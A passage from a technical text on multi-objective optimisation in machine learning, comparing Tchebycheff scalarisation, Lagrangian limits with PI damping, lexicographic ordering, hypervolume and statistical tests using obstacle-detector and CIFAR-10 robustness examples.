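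*PINNverse* (2025), a paper on networks that solve differential equations, states that the fronts of neural networks typically have both convex and concave regions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, describe the front between robustness to different attacks as locally concave. Their reason is that training against one attack can weaken robustness to another. This shows that a trade-off exists but not that the front is concave, since convex fronts have trade-offs too.

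*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which edits trained networks to meet new requirements, compared the weighted sum with a search method that doesn't assume convexity. The two fronts looked similar on a task of reducing bias in predictions from census data, although the weighted sum needed more trials to cover its front. The search method's guarantee holds only for the training data, so a gap between the fronts on that data may not matter on new data.

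The CIFAR-10 results for TRADES also look convex, since robust accuracy rose by less with each further point of clean accuracy given up. This is weak evidence that the trade-off itself is convex, because a weighted sum tends to produce only models that fit this pattern. A developer looking for concave stretches needs a method that can reach them.

### Minimising the worst shortfall

The developer can reach detector B by squaring both errors before adding them. B then has the lowest score, clean error² + w × robust error², for w between about 0.046 and 0.070. Raising the power further increases the influence of the largest term, until only that term counts.

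Tchebycheff scalarisation (also spelled Chebyshev) uses the largest term alone. The developer picks a reference value for each objective, usually the best value any model reaches, and measures how far each model falls short of it. The score is the largest weighted shortfall. Here the best clean error is 4% and the best robust error is 20%. With a weight of 1 on clean error and 0.25 on robust error:

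| Detector | Clean shortfall | 0.25 × robust shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 6.25 | 8 |

B wins, and it does so for every weight on robust error between 0.15 and about 0.45.

The method can select any undominated model that is worse than the reference on every objective. For example, it selects B when the weight is 6/22, or about 0.27, which makes B's two weighted shortfalls equal. A detector with a lower score would need a smaller shortfall than B on both objectives, so it would dominate B, and no detector does. On a plot, models with equal scores lie on a right-angled corner. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that such a corner can touch a front of any shape, including the concave parts that a straight line can't touch.

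This method also works for the cosine example. Minimising the larger of cos x and c·sin x gives the x where the two are equal, so c = 4/3 gives the solution with sin x = 0.6. A small change in c now moves the solution only slightly.

The developer still has to choose the weights and the reference. With a weight of 0.2 on robust error, B wins in the table above. If the developer sets the reference for clean error to 0% instead of 4%, A wins with 8, against 10 for B. Finding the best value of each objective may also take a separate training run per objective.

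Training is also less smooth, because only the largest term affects a given step and the program may switch back and forth between terms. When scores tie, the method may choose a dominated model. For example, a detector with 10% clean error and 43% robust error would score 6, the same as B in the table. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum breaks such ties.

### Guarding against the worst mixture of weights

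A team that can't agree on weights may be able to agree on a range. In 2020, Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues, in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, proposed training the model for the least favourable weights in that range:

minimise over θ: max over λ in Λ of (λ₁L₁ + … + λₚLₚ)

Each λ is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ contains all the sets the team considers possible. If Λ contains every such set, the worst one puts all its weight on the largest loss. The method then amounts to Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and a reference point of zero.

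Scaling is therefore essential. Robust error is never lower than clean error, so the worst mixture of the raw errors puts all its weight on robust error, and the method selects C whatever its clean error is. Cortes and colleagues normalise the losses first. If both errors run from 0 to 1 over A, B and C, then A has scaled errors of 0 and 1, B has 0.60 and 0.55, and C has 1 and 0. The table gives each detector's worst total for three ranges of the weight on robust error:

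| Weight on robust error | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | A or C |

The team therefore chooses a range and a scaling instead of a single weight. If the range is too narrow, the method behaves like an ordinary weighted sum and misses B again.

The training program alternates between adjusting the model to lower the current mixture of losses and shifting the mixture towards the losses that are high. Cortes and colleagues prove that this converges when the losses and the set of models are convex, and report good results for deep networks too. The proof doesn't cover concave fronts. In the cosine example, the training program would drift away from the balanced point, because for any fixed mixture the total is lowest at an end of the interval. Minimising the larger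 of the two terms directly avoids this problem.

### Filling the gaps at random

Randomness in the training steps doesn't change which models minimise the total, so it gives no reason to expect different runs to land in the gaps. Wang and colleagues analyse training that picks one attack at random for each step. If the average probability of picking each attack settles to a fixed value, training ends up minimising a weighted sum with those values as weights. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, but their experiments with 21 attacks agree with it. On CIFAR-10, random picking gave an average robust accuracy of 51.4%, compared with 51.5% for averaging over all attacks at every step. Random picking took about a twentieth of the time but didn't reach a different trade-off.

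A run may also stop in a gap because the developer ends it early. The trade-off then depends on the starting point and the stopping time, and the next run may not reproduce it.

A more serious proposal, from Hu and colleagues, is to train two networks and pick one at random to answer each input. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the two losses, so the front of all such mixtures is convex. If the draw picks A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, the average clean error is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 14 = 10%, and the average robust error is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%. The mixture has the same clean error as B and 6 points less robust error, so a team that cares only about these two averages has no reason to choose B.

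A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, usually has to cover more than averages. The mixture must meet its deadline even when C answers, and C takes 40 ms, compared with 25 ms for B. Investigators can reproduce a failure only if the system recorded the draw. The mixture does make it harder for an attacker who gets one attempt and doesn't know the draw, because the altered image has to fool both networks. But a sticker on a stop sign stays in view for many images, and the chance that A answers at least once in five images is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Drawing once per car instead of once per image avoids this, but it permanently gives 40% of the cars detector A.

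Suppose the requirements are a clean error of at most 11% and a robust error of at most 50%. B meets both. The mixture of A and C also meets both on average, but A exceeds the limit on robust error and C exceeds the limit on clean error, so every answer comes from a detector that the team would have rejected if it were used alone.

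## Setting limits instead of weights

A team that knows which levels of robust error and run-time it needs can state those levels directly, instead of searching for weights that happen to produce them. For the obstacle detectors, it might decide to

minimise clean error, subject to robust error ≤ 45% and run-time ≤ 33 ms

The 33 ms limit would suit a camera that records 30 images per second. Clean error is now the only objective, and the two inequalities are constraints. A model that meets both constraints is feasible.

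| Detector | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) | Run-time (ms) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 18 | No, robust error 15 points too high |
| B | 10 | 42 | 25 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 20 | 40 | No, 7 ms too slow |
| D | 12 | 45 | 27 | Yes |

The team chooses B because it has a lower clean error than D, although no weighting of clean and robust error could select B. Ramirez and colleagues note that setting limits can select every Pareto-optimal trade-off. If the team sets the limits at an undominated model's own robust error and run-time, no other model can meet them with a lower clean error, because such a model would dominate the first.

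### A limit is a claim that others can check

A limit such as "robust error is at most 45%" describes what a finished model must achieve, which a weight of 0.3 on robust error does not, so a colleague, a customer or a regulator can test whether the model meets it and dispute the claim. Suppose a developer lowers w from 0.3 to 0.2 in the score clean error + w × robust error. The selected detector changes from C to A, and robust error rises from 20% to 60%, but in the project's records the change looks like routine tuning. To select A under a limit, the developer would have to raise the limit from 45% to 60%, and anyone who compared the two versions could see how much more robust error was now allowed.

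Ramirez and colleagues conclude that fixed weights inherently weaken accountability. However, a team that trains with weights can still write "at most 45%" in its safety requirements and reject every model that fails to meet them. A hazard analysis produces such limits anyway. The argument is strongest when the training code is the only record of what the developers were aiming for.

### How a multiplier replaces the weight

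Applying limits to detectors that are already trained only requires discarding those that fail to meet them. Training a model to meet a limit is harder, because any gradient step can make the model violate it.

Some limits depend only on the model's design, so developers can enforce them directly. A network's run-time hardly depends on the values of its parameters, so developers can pick an architecture that meets 33 ms on the car's computer and train only that one. They can also search only among decision trees with at most 12 leaves. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing limits directly wherever the problem allows it, because every model produced during training or search then meets the limit.

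Robust error does depend on the parameters. The Lagrangian method handles it by keeping the weighted sum but letting the training program adjust the weight, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Let f(θ) be the loss on clean images, g(θ) the robust error and b its limit, here 0.45. The problem becomes

minimise over θ: max over λ ≥ 0 of f(θ) + λ·(g(θ) − b)

If θ breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so the total grows without bound as λ increases. If θ meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the total is largest at λ = 0, where it equals f(θ). As long as some θ meets the limit, minimizing this maximum over θ therefore gives the θ with the lowest clean loss that meets the limit.

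In practice, the program alternates between two small steps:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g(θ) − b))

θ ← θ − step length × gradient of [f(θ) + λ·g(θ)]

The multiplier λ usually starts at zero. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model is within it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The second line is an ordinary training step on a weighted sum with weight λ. If η is zero, λ never changes, and the method is the same as using a fixed weight.

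Robust error is a count and has no useful gradient, so the second line needs a smooth substitute, such as the loss on attacked images. The first line needs only the value of g, so it can use the count itself. The multiplier therefore depends on the robust error named in the requirement, even though the parameters are updated using a substitute.

Each limit adds only a few arithmetic operations per step. Ramirez and colleagues found that a run with a multiplier took 5.2% longer than one with a fixed weight on a small classification task, and 1.6% longer on the sparsity task, where searching for a fixed weight had taken seven runs.

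### Overshoot, oscillation and damping

With the plain update, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late. The table shows an invented training run with η = 2 and a limit of 45%. The last column shows what a damped update, explained below, would do with the same robust errors.

| Step | Robust error (%) | Violation g − b | λ, plain | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
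| 2 | 55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 43 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

At step 4 the model meets the limit, but the plain multiplier is still near its highest value, so training continues to lower robust error even though this reduces clean accuracy. Once λ has fallen far enough, training may give robustness too little weight until the model breaks the limit again. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) attributes the oscillations to such cycles, in which the multiplier changes too much and then too little.

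Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, derive the same behaviour from the equations. Under plain updates, the parameters move like a forced oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The curvature of the objective and the constraint should provide the friction that calms this motion. In the cosine example that curvature is negative, so there is no friction to stop the swings.

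Control engineers have a standard remedy. A proportional-integral (PI) controller sets the multiplier from the accumulated violation and the current violation together. Compared with the plain update, each step gains an extra term:

κ × (violation now − violation one step earlier)

The last column of the table uses κ = 2. At step 3, the plain update would raise λ by 0.06, but the extra term is 2 × (0.03 − 0.10) = −0.14. Robust error is dropping fast, so λ falls by 0.08 even though the model still breaks the limit.

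Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network whose layers could each keep at most 30% of their parameters. With plain updates, the layers ended 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With damping, they ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above the limit, and accuracy was 86.2%. The excess pruning with plain updates lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

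The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a penalty on the squared violation to the objective. The slope of a squared violation is proportional to the violation, so the effective weight on g becomes λ + c·(g − b), or zero if that is negative, where c sets the strength of the penalty. Like PI control, this combines the accumulated violation with the current one. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent when the program takes one gradient step per multiplier update. With enough damping, PI control can therefore converge to solutions that plain updates cannot reach, provided training starts close enough to them. In the cosine example, it found the right solution at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried. If the program takes several training steps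 per multiplier update, the equivalence no longer holds, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the augmented Lagrangian.

Damping is one more setting to tune. Too much damping can make the loss far steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training. On the sparsity task, Sohrabi and colleagues found that increasing the damping reduced the overshoot at first, but increasing it further left the network above the limit. They suggest finding the right value by bisection, which brings back part of the search that the multiplier was supposed to replace.

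The extra term is also sensitive to noise, because it depends on the difference between two measurements and amplifies random variation in both. Sohrabi and colleagues averaged over many measurements to avoid this in a fairness experiment, where a model had to give ten groups positive predictions at the same rate. The largest violation was 20% without constraints and still about 1.7% with them, whichever update they used. A developer who needs a robust error of at most 45% should therefore train for a somewhat lower limit.

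*Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reported that developers mostly avoided the Lagrangian method for deep networks because of such problems and used penalties instead. Software libraries now provide the method, and Ramirez and colleagues list applications with up to 100 fairness groups. They also cite Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that uses human feedback to train language models to be as helpful as possible while meeting a safety threshold.

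### An experiment with a 70% target

Ramirez and colleagues also used a multiplier to train their small classifier, whose average probability for one class had jumped past the 70% target as the fixed weight rose. The model is linear and must separate 400 points split evenly between two classes, so reaching the target lowers its accuracy. The team reused the 20 fixed weights as step sizes η for the multiplier.

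| Result | Fixed weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within one point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average probability in the other runs | 50–54% (14 runs), 75–99.5% (6 runs) | 50–60% (5 runs) |
| Accuracy of the run closest to the target | 74% | 84% |

The five failures with a multiplier had the smallest step sizes, so λ rose too slowly to reach its final value in 10,000 steps. One of these step sizes was zero, so λ could not change. Without a target, the model reached 99.75% accuracy. Meeting the target lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The closest fixed weight overshot the target and lowered accuracy by another 10 points, to 75%.

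Ramirez and colleagues caution that a finer sweep of fixed weights might succeed, and the results with multipliers support this. In all 15 successful runs, the multiplier settled between 1.83 and 1.86 with plain updates. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have hit the target too. The experiment is therefore evidence that a multiplier finds a suitable weight with little tuning, but not that fixed weights cannot reach this target.

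The comparison is also limited because it uses a linear model and measures accuracy only on the training data. Five of the 15 runs counted as successful finished below 70%, by up to 0.07 points, and would fail a strict requirement.

The final multiplier gives the exchange rate between the target and the loss at the limit. Lowering the target from 70% to 69% would reduce the loss by about 0.01 × 1.83, or 0.018. A developer who uses a fixed weight has to choose this rate before knowing what level it will produce.

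### Limits in adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) trained robust image classifiers to minimize the loss on attacked images while keeping the loss on clean images within a limit. In one run they report, the clean loss was above its limit at first, so the multiplier rose and training concentrated on clean images. After several passes through the data, the model met the limit, the multiplier fell, and training could concentrate on attacked images.

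They also trained the same kind of network with the multiplier held fixed. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| Clean loss at most 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Clean loss at most 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Clean loss at most 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on clean loss | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight of 1.0 on clean loss | 84.5 | 45.8 |

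Robey and colleagues conclude that their method's robustness relies on adjusting the multiplier during training. The table supports this only weakly. The fixed weight of 0.1 gives higher clean and robust accuracy than the limit of 0.5. Compared with the limit of 0.8, its clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.6 points lower. Differences this small could come from the random seed, and testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness.

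A limit such as "clean loss at most 0.8" is unsuitable for a safety requirement because cross-entropy has no direct meaning for a driver or a regulator. A developer who needs 85% clean accuracy has to try several loss limits to find one that achieves it, much as they would search for a weight.

The theoretical result is a better argument for the method. For a weighted sum, classical learning theory guarantees only that the total loss on new data will be close to the total in training, so one term can be worse if another is better. Robey and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for the limit, assuming that the class of models is rich enough, that some model meets the limit with room to spare, and that each loss on the training data is close to its value on new data. Under these assumptions, the clean loss on new data exceeds the limit by no more than a sampling error, which shrinks as the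 training set grows. But the guarantee applies to an exact solution of the optimisation problem, which gradient training may not find.

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit while making CLIP more robust. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a program can match a picture with a description. *LORE* minimises how far an attack can move an image's embedding, and limits how far the clean image's embedding may drift from the original network's. A small second network computes a separate multiplier for each image.

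Khodabandeh and colleagues report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than a fixed weight gives. Some of the advantage comes from the separate multipliers, since a version with one multiplier for all images did significantly worse. The limit guarantees little, because an image can stay within it and still end up with a different label. In one experiment, the limit allowed a squared drift of up to 10% of the embedding's squared length. By their bound, the similarity between an image and a text can then change by up to 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1.

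### Strict priority order

A team that knows which property matters most but has no required level for it can use lexicographic optimisation, which compares two models on the most important objective and considers the next objective only if they tie. According to Freitas, developers usually treat models as tied when the difference between them is within a tolerance, often 1% to 5% of the objective's range.

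In an example from Freitas, recall (the share of cancers that a model finds) ranks above precision (the share of its positive results that are right). One model has a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.50, and the other has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.65. With a tolerance of 0.01, the models tie on recall, and the second is chosen for its higher precision. A doctor should know about this trade-off, because the second model misses one more of every 100 cancers.

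Tolerances can also produce circular results. Suppose accuracy ranks above size, the tolerance is 1 point, and a team has three decision trees. Tree X has 90.0% accuracy and 12 leaves, Y has 89.2% and 9 leaves, and Z has 88.4% and 6 leaves. Y beats X because they tie on accuracy and Y is smaller. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because it is 1.6 points more accurate, which exceeds the tolerance. The winner therefore depends on the order of the comparisons. The team can avoid this by keeping every tree within 1 point of the best accuracy and choosing the smallest of them, which is Y. This is equivalent to setting a lower limit of 89% on accuracy.

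A priority order keeps rewarding improvement on the first criterion even after a detector is good enough on it. If robust error comes first, C ranks highest of the four detectors with a robust error of 20%, although it is too slow for the camera. A team that has limits can instead give top priority to minimising the amount by which a detector exceeds them. B and D then tie at zero, and B ranks first because its clean error is lower.

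In *Enhancing Multi-Objective Machine Learning with an Optimized Lexicographic Approach*, Fernandes and Medeiros use a priority order in training. Their program first lowers a small network's cross-entropy until it stops improving on validation data. It then shrinks the network's parameters, with a tolerance that controls how much the cross-entropy may rise again. On MNIST, they trained 33 complete networks, one for each tolerance.

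Their tolerances are multiples of the cross-entropy and far larger than the few percent that Freitas describes. Accuracy stayed near 96% up to a tolerance of about 20, but fell to 9% beyond 24. The cross-entropy was about 0.1 before the second stage, so a tolerance of 24 allowed it to rise by about 2.4. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the program could shrink the parameters almost to zero. Fernandes and Medeiros picked the best tolerance by rescaling both objectives and averaging them, which is a weighted sum with equal weights.

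### Objections to limits

Weights still suit properties without a natural threshold, such as the size of a decision tree. One training run can combine weights and limits, for example by minimising clean error plus a small penalty per leaf, subject to a limit on missed high-risk patients.

A limit may be impossible to meet. If the team lowered the limit on robust error to 40% and kept the run-time limit at 33 ms, none of the four detectors would qualify. In training, the multiplier would keep growing, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning sign. A weighted sum gives no such warning, since it always selects some model. The warning isn't conclusive, because a multiplier also keeps growing when training is slow. If the limit can't be met, the team needs a different architecture, more data or a changed requirement, and the people responsible for safety should decide whether to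 change the requirement.

A model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. A large network may classify nearly all its training images correctly even under attack. The multiplier then falls to zero, although robust error on new images may still be far above 45%. Ramirez and colleagues correctly reply that fixed weights have the same weakness, but that doesn't help a team that needs the limit to hold on the road. The team can measure the violation on held-back images when it updates the multiplier, and train for a stricter limit than it needs. It still has to test the finished model on images not used in either step.

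Setting a limit on a proxy doesn't make the proxy more accurate. A team could require a correlation of at least 0.9 between two explanation methods and still have a model that nobody understands. A rising multiplier may even worsen the problem, because it increases the pressure to improve the measured number by any means, including gradient masking. A limit on robust error should therefore specify both the attack and the maximum error allowed.

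Finally, a model gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires. Suppose the team trains a new detector, G, with a clean error of 9.9%, a robust error of 45% and a run-time of 33 ms. G meets both limits and has a slightly lower clean error than B, so it wins. But B is 8 ms faster and fails on three fewer of every 100 attacked inputs, and most engineers would accept an extra 0.1 points of clean error for that. The team can correct this by keeping the limits and minimising clean error + 0.1 × robust error. B then scores 14.2 and G scores 14.4, so B wins. The limits are still necessary, because without them A would win with a score of 10.

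## Comparing candidate models and deciding between them

A team can use weights and limits only to choose among the models it has trained, and four detectors may not include a good one. Many developers therefore search for a set of candidates first and choose a trade-off after seeing what is achievable.

### Searching for a set of models

The search varies the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers or β in TRADES. The weights in a weighted sum are hyperparameters too, so sweeping them is a simple search of this kind. Each trial trains a model with one combination of settings and measures it on every objective. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods. The simplest is random search, which draws the settings at random and keeps every model that no other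 model dominates.

Evolutionary algorithms use the results of earlier trials to choose new settings. They start with a population of settings, pick the better ones as parents, mix the settings of two parents or change some at random, train the resulting models and discard the worst. NSGA-II, one of the most popular, ranks models by first sorting them into layers. Among the obstacle detectors, A, B and C form the first layer because no detector dominates them, and D goes into the second. Within a layer, the models that are best on any one objective rank highest, and the others rank higher the further they are from their neighbours. This stops the population from gathering around one trade-off.

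Bayesian optimisation does more calculation between trials to reduce the number of training runs. It fits a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses settings whose predicted results are good or very uncertain. The ParEGO method draws new weights at random before each trial and combines the objectives into a Tchebycheff score, so it can also reach concave parts of the front. In one of Karl and colleagues' examples, researchers ran 500 ParEGO trials to find models that predict the quality of white wine. The four objectives were prediction error, the number of features and two measures of how complicated the features' effects are.

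No search method is best on every task. Karl and colleagues cite a fairness task on which random search beat ParEGO and two other Bayesian methods, but also other comparisons that Bayesian methods won. A team that uses a sophisticated search should therefore compare it with random search over the same number of training runs. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization in the Age of Deep Learning* introduces PriMO, which also uses developers' beliefs about which settings work well for each objective, and reports state-of-the-art results on eight benchmarks. Such beliefs can speed up a search, but they don't determine which trade-off is acceptable.

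### Measuring a set by its hypervolume

To compare two searches, a developer needs a score for a whole set of models. The most popular is the hypervolume. With two objectives, the developer picks a reference point worse than every model on the front, then measures the area of all points that are better than the reference and that at least one model matches or beats on both objectives.

Take clean error and robust error as the objectives, and a reference point of 15% and 65%. Between 4% and 10% clean error, only A counts, and it covers a strip 65 − 60 = 5 points high, with an area of 6 × 5 = 30. From 10% to 14%, B covers 4 × 23 = 92, and from 14% to 15%, C covers 1 × 45 = 45. The hypervolume is 167. The table shows how much of it would disappear without each detector, for this reference point and for a more distant one:

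| Detector | Loss, reference 15% and 65% | Loss, reference 20% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 |
| B | 72 | 72 |
| C | 22 | 132 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

B contributes a lot under both reference points, although no weighted sum of these two errors selects it. C contributes the least of the three undominated detectors under the first reference point and the most under the second. Some evolutionary algorithms discard the model with the smallest contribution, so the choice of reference point can determine whether the search keeps C, the most robust detector.

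If one set of models dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. But a set can also have the larger hypervolume without dominating, because it includes models that nobody would use, such as detectors with a robust error above 60%.

Karl and colleagues warn that objectives on different scales can bias the hypervolume, and recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1. Changing an objective's units does no harm if the developer also converts the reference point. But the SMS-EGO method places the reference point one unit beyond the worst value on each objective, so its position depends on whether run-time is measured in milliseconds or seconds.

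### Why more objectives make the search harder

Dominance becomes less useful for separating good models from bad ones as objectives are added. Suppose a search produces 100 models whose scores on different objectives are unrelated. On average, about 5 of them are undominated with two objectives, 28 with four and 82 with eight. With eight objectives, sorting by dominance therefore gives an evolutionary algorithm little basis for choosing parents.

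Covering the front also takes more models as objectives are added. With weights in steps of one tenth, ParEGO has 11 weight combinations for two objectives and 286 for four. Karl and colleagues therefore see a case for using preferences earlier, so that the search uses its training runs on trade-offs that somebody might accept. For the obstacle detectors, the 33 ms run-time limit narrows the search in this way.

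A team should also leave out objectives that duplicate others or that aren't in the requirements. It can find duplicates only by measuring how the objectives vary together.

### Training for robustness, stability and sparsity together

*Holistic deep learning* (Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) adds three properties to the training objective, separately and in every combination. It compares the resulting eight methods, including ordinary training, on 45 tabular datasets and three small-image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

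For robustness, the program estimates how far an attack could reduce the correct class's lead over each of the other classes. It multiplies the attack limit ρ by the sum of the absolute slopes of that lead with respect to the input values. If the lead is 2, the slopes sum to 50 and ρ is 0.01, the loss treats the lead as 1.5. This estimate takes less computation than a PGD search but is exact only if the network is linear within the attack limit.

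A model is stable if its accuracy depends little on which examples are in the training set. To encourage this, Bertsimas and colleagues minimise the average loss over the hardest examples, for instance the 70% with the largest losses. They score stability as the lowest test accuracy among ten models trained on different splits of the data. Sparsity is the share of parameters equal to zero. The sparsity term penalises gates, like the run-time penalty on filters, but uses one gate for each parameter.

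The table compares ordinary training with all three terms together. The attack limit is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other two datasets (all values in %):

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Lowest of ten accuracies | Parameters at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 91.8 | 78.7 | 91.5 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all terms | 92.1 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 26.8 |
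| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2 | 49.6 | 99.1 | 0 |
| MNIST, all terms | 99.3 | 76.0 | 99.2 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 70.1 | 26.7 | 69.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, all terms | 69.3 | 30.6 | 68.8 | 47.8 |

On the first two datasets, the combined method improved all four measures at once. On CIFAR-10 it cost 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Bertsimas and colleagues also report that the terms help each other, for example that stability and sparsity further improve robustness. Accuracy under attack for different combinations shows how much this depends on the data:

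| Terms added to the loss | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 81.1 | 78.4 | 27.1 |
| Robustness and sparsity | 86.9 | 74.7 | 27.4 |
| Robustness and stability | 86.8 | 79.5 | 29.1 |
| Stability and sparsity | 80.2 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

Adding a sparsity term to the robustness term raised accuracy under attack by 5.8 points on Fashion-MNIST and lowered it by 3.7 points on MNIST. Without the robustness term, stability and sparsity together reduced accuracy under attack on MNIST from 49.6% to 27.7%. Some of these differences may come from the hyperparameters, which Bertsimas and colleagues chose separately for each method by the best average rank on the four measures. Average rank is itself a weighted sum with equal weights.

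The experiments also tested robustness only against PGD. The robustness term shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so the gains need to be confirmed with an attack that uses no gradients. Training with all three terms took about 16 times as long as ordinary training, mostly because the sparsity method needs five rounds. Bertsimas and colleagues didn't measure interpretability or run-time, and the scattered zeros that the sparsity method produces rarely shorten run-time.

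The gains in clean accuracy were largest on tabular datasets where ordinary training reached between 70% and 90%. No method improved clean accuracy significantly where ordinary training exceeded 90%. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, offer an explanation for this kind of pattern: a robustness term also protects against overfitting, which helps when training data are scarce but not when the model already fits well. A safety-critical model should already fit well, so its developers have less reason to expect a robustness term to improve clean accuracy.

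A team cannot safely assume in advance that adding a term to the objective will help or that it will conflict with other goals. With three optional terms, the team can train all eight combinations, as Bertsimas and colleagues did. If that takes too much computation, the team should at least train one model with none of the terms. A term that improves its own property without measurably worsening any other requires no trade-off, and the team can remove a term that improves nothing.

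### Testing whether a model meets its limit

The limits from the earlier example allow a robust error of at most 45%, and B has 42%. Whether that is good enough depends on the number of test inputs, because another sample of images would have given a slightly different result. For a measured error p on n independent inputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

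With a measured error of 42%, B passes on 1,000 inputs because its bound is 44.6%, but fails on 500 because its bound is 45.6%. It needs at least 733 inputs to pass at that error.

A good detector can also fail the test by chance. To pass with 1,000 inputs, a detector may get at most 424 of them wrong under attack. A detector whose true robust error is exactly 42% has a 39% chance of failing. With about 2,300 inputs, this chance drops to 10%. A team should therefore choose the test size based on the margin it expects between the model's robust error and the limit.

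Each limit needs its own test, and for run-time the rule of three gives the number of runs needed. If a model must pass every test at the 95% level, a model that breaks at least one limit still has at most a 5% chance of approval. These bounds account only for chance in the choice of test inputs, not for an attack stronger than the one tested or for fog that doesn't appear in the test images.

### The best of many candidates looks better than it is

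The calculation for B assumes that the team tested only B. Suppose instead that a search produced 20 detectors, each with a true robust error just above 45%. None of them meets the limit, but each has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 1,000 inputs. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lowest measured error among the 20 would average about 42%, the same as B's result. Testing all the detectors on the same images makes their results rise and fall together, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

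The same thing happens to a whole Pareto front. Karl and colleagues point out that most models that seem undominated in a noisy comparison had lucky evaluations, so the front looks better than it is. Some truly undominated models are also left off it because their evaluations were unlucky.

Noise can make a trade-off appear where none exists. Súkeník and Lampert construct an example in which a coin toss decides the right answer for every input. Any classifier is then wrong half the time on new data, so the best choice is the simplest one, which always gives the same answer. But a more complicated classifier can fit more of the coin tosses in the training data, so the front seems to show accuracy improving with complexity. A hospital could therefore accept a decision tree too complex to read in return for an accuracy gain that would not carry over to new patients.

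The remedy is to test only the chosen model, on data used in neither training nor the comparison. If that model fails and the team tries the next candidate on the same data, the team is selecting again and needs new data or a stricter test. To allow for 20 candidates, it can divide the 5% error rate by 20 and use a 99.75% confidence bound for each. B's bound with 1,000 inputs would then be 46.4%, and B would need roughly 2,100 inputs to pass.

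Selection also favours models that score well because of a weakness in the measurement. If a search compares hundreds of networks under PGD, those with misleading gradients have an advantage, as some of the TRADES networks with a low β did. The final test therefore needs a different attack as well as different images.

### The judgement of harm inside a weight

Suppose models A and C have both passed every test that applies to them. A is wrong on 4% of undisturbed images and 60% of attacked ones, while C is wrong on 14% and 20%. C is the better choice only if attacks are frequent enough or harmful enough.

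Let q be the share of images that an attacker alters, and let an error on an attacked image do h times as much harm as an ordinary error. The expected harm per image is then proportional to

(1 − q) × clean error + q × h × robust error

Dividing by 1 − q gives the familiar score, clean error + w × robust error, with

w = q × h / (1 − q)

C beats A when w is above 0.25. If all errors are equally harmful, C is the better choice only when more than 20% of images are attacked. If attackers alter one image in 1,000, C is better only when an error under attack is more than about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary one. An engineer who sets w to 0.5 because training went well has implicitly assumed, at that attack rate, that it is about 500 times as harmful, without anyone discussing it.

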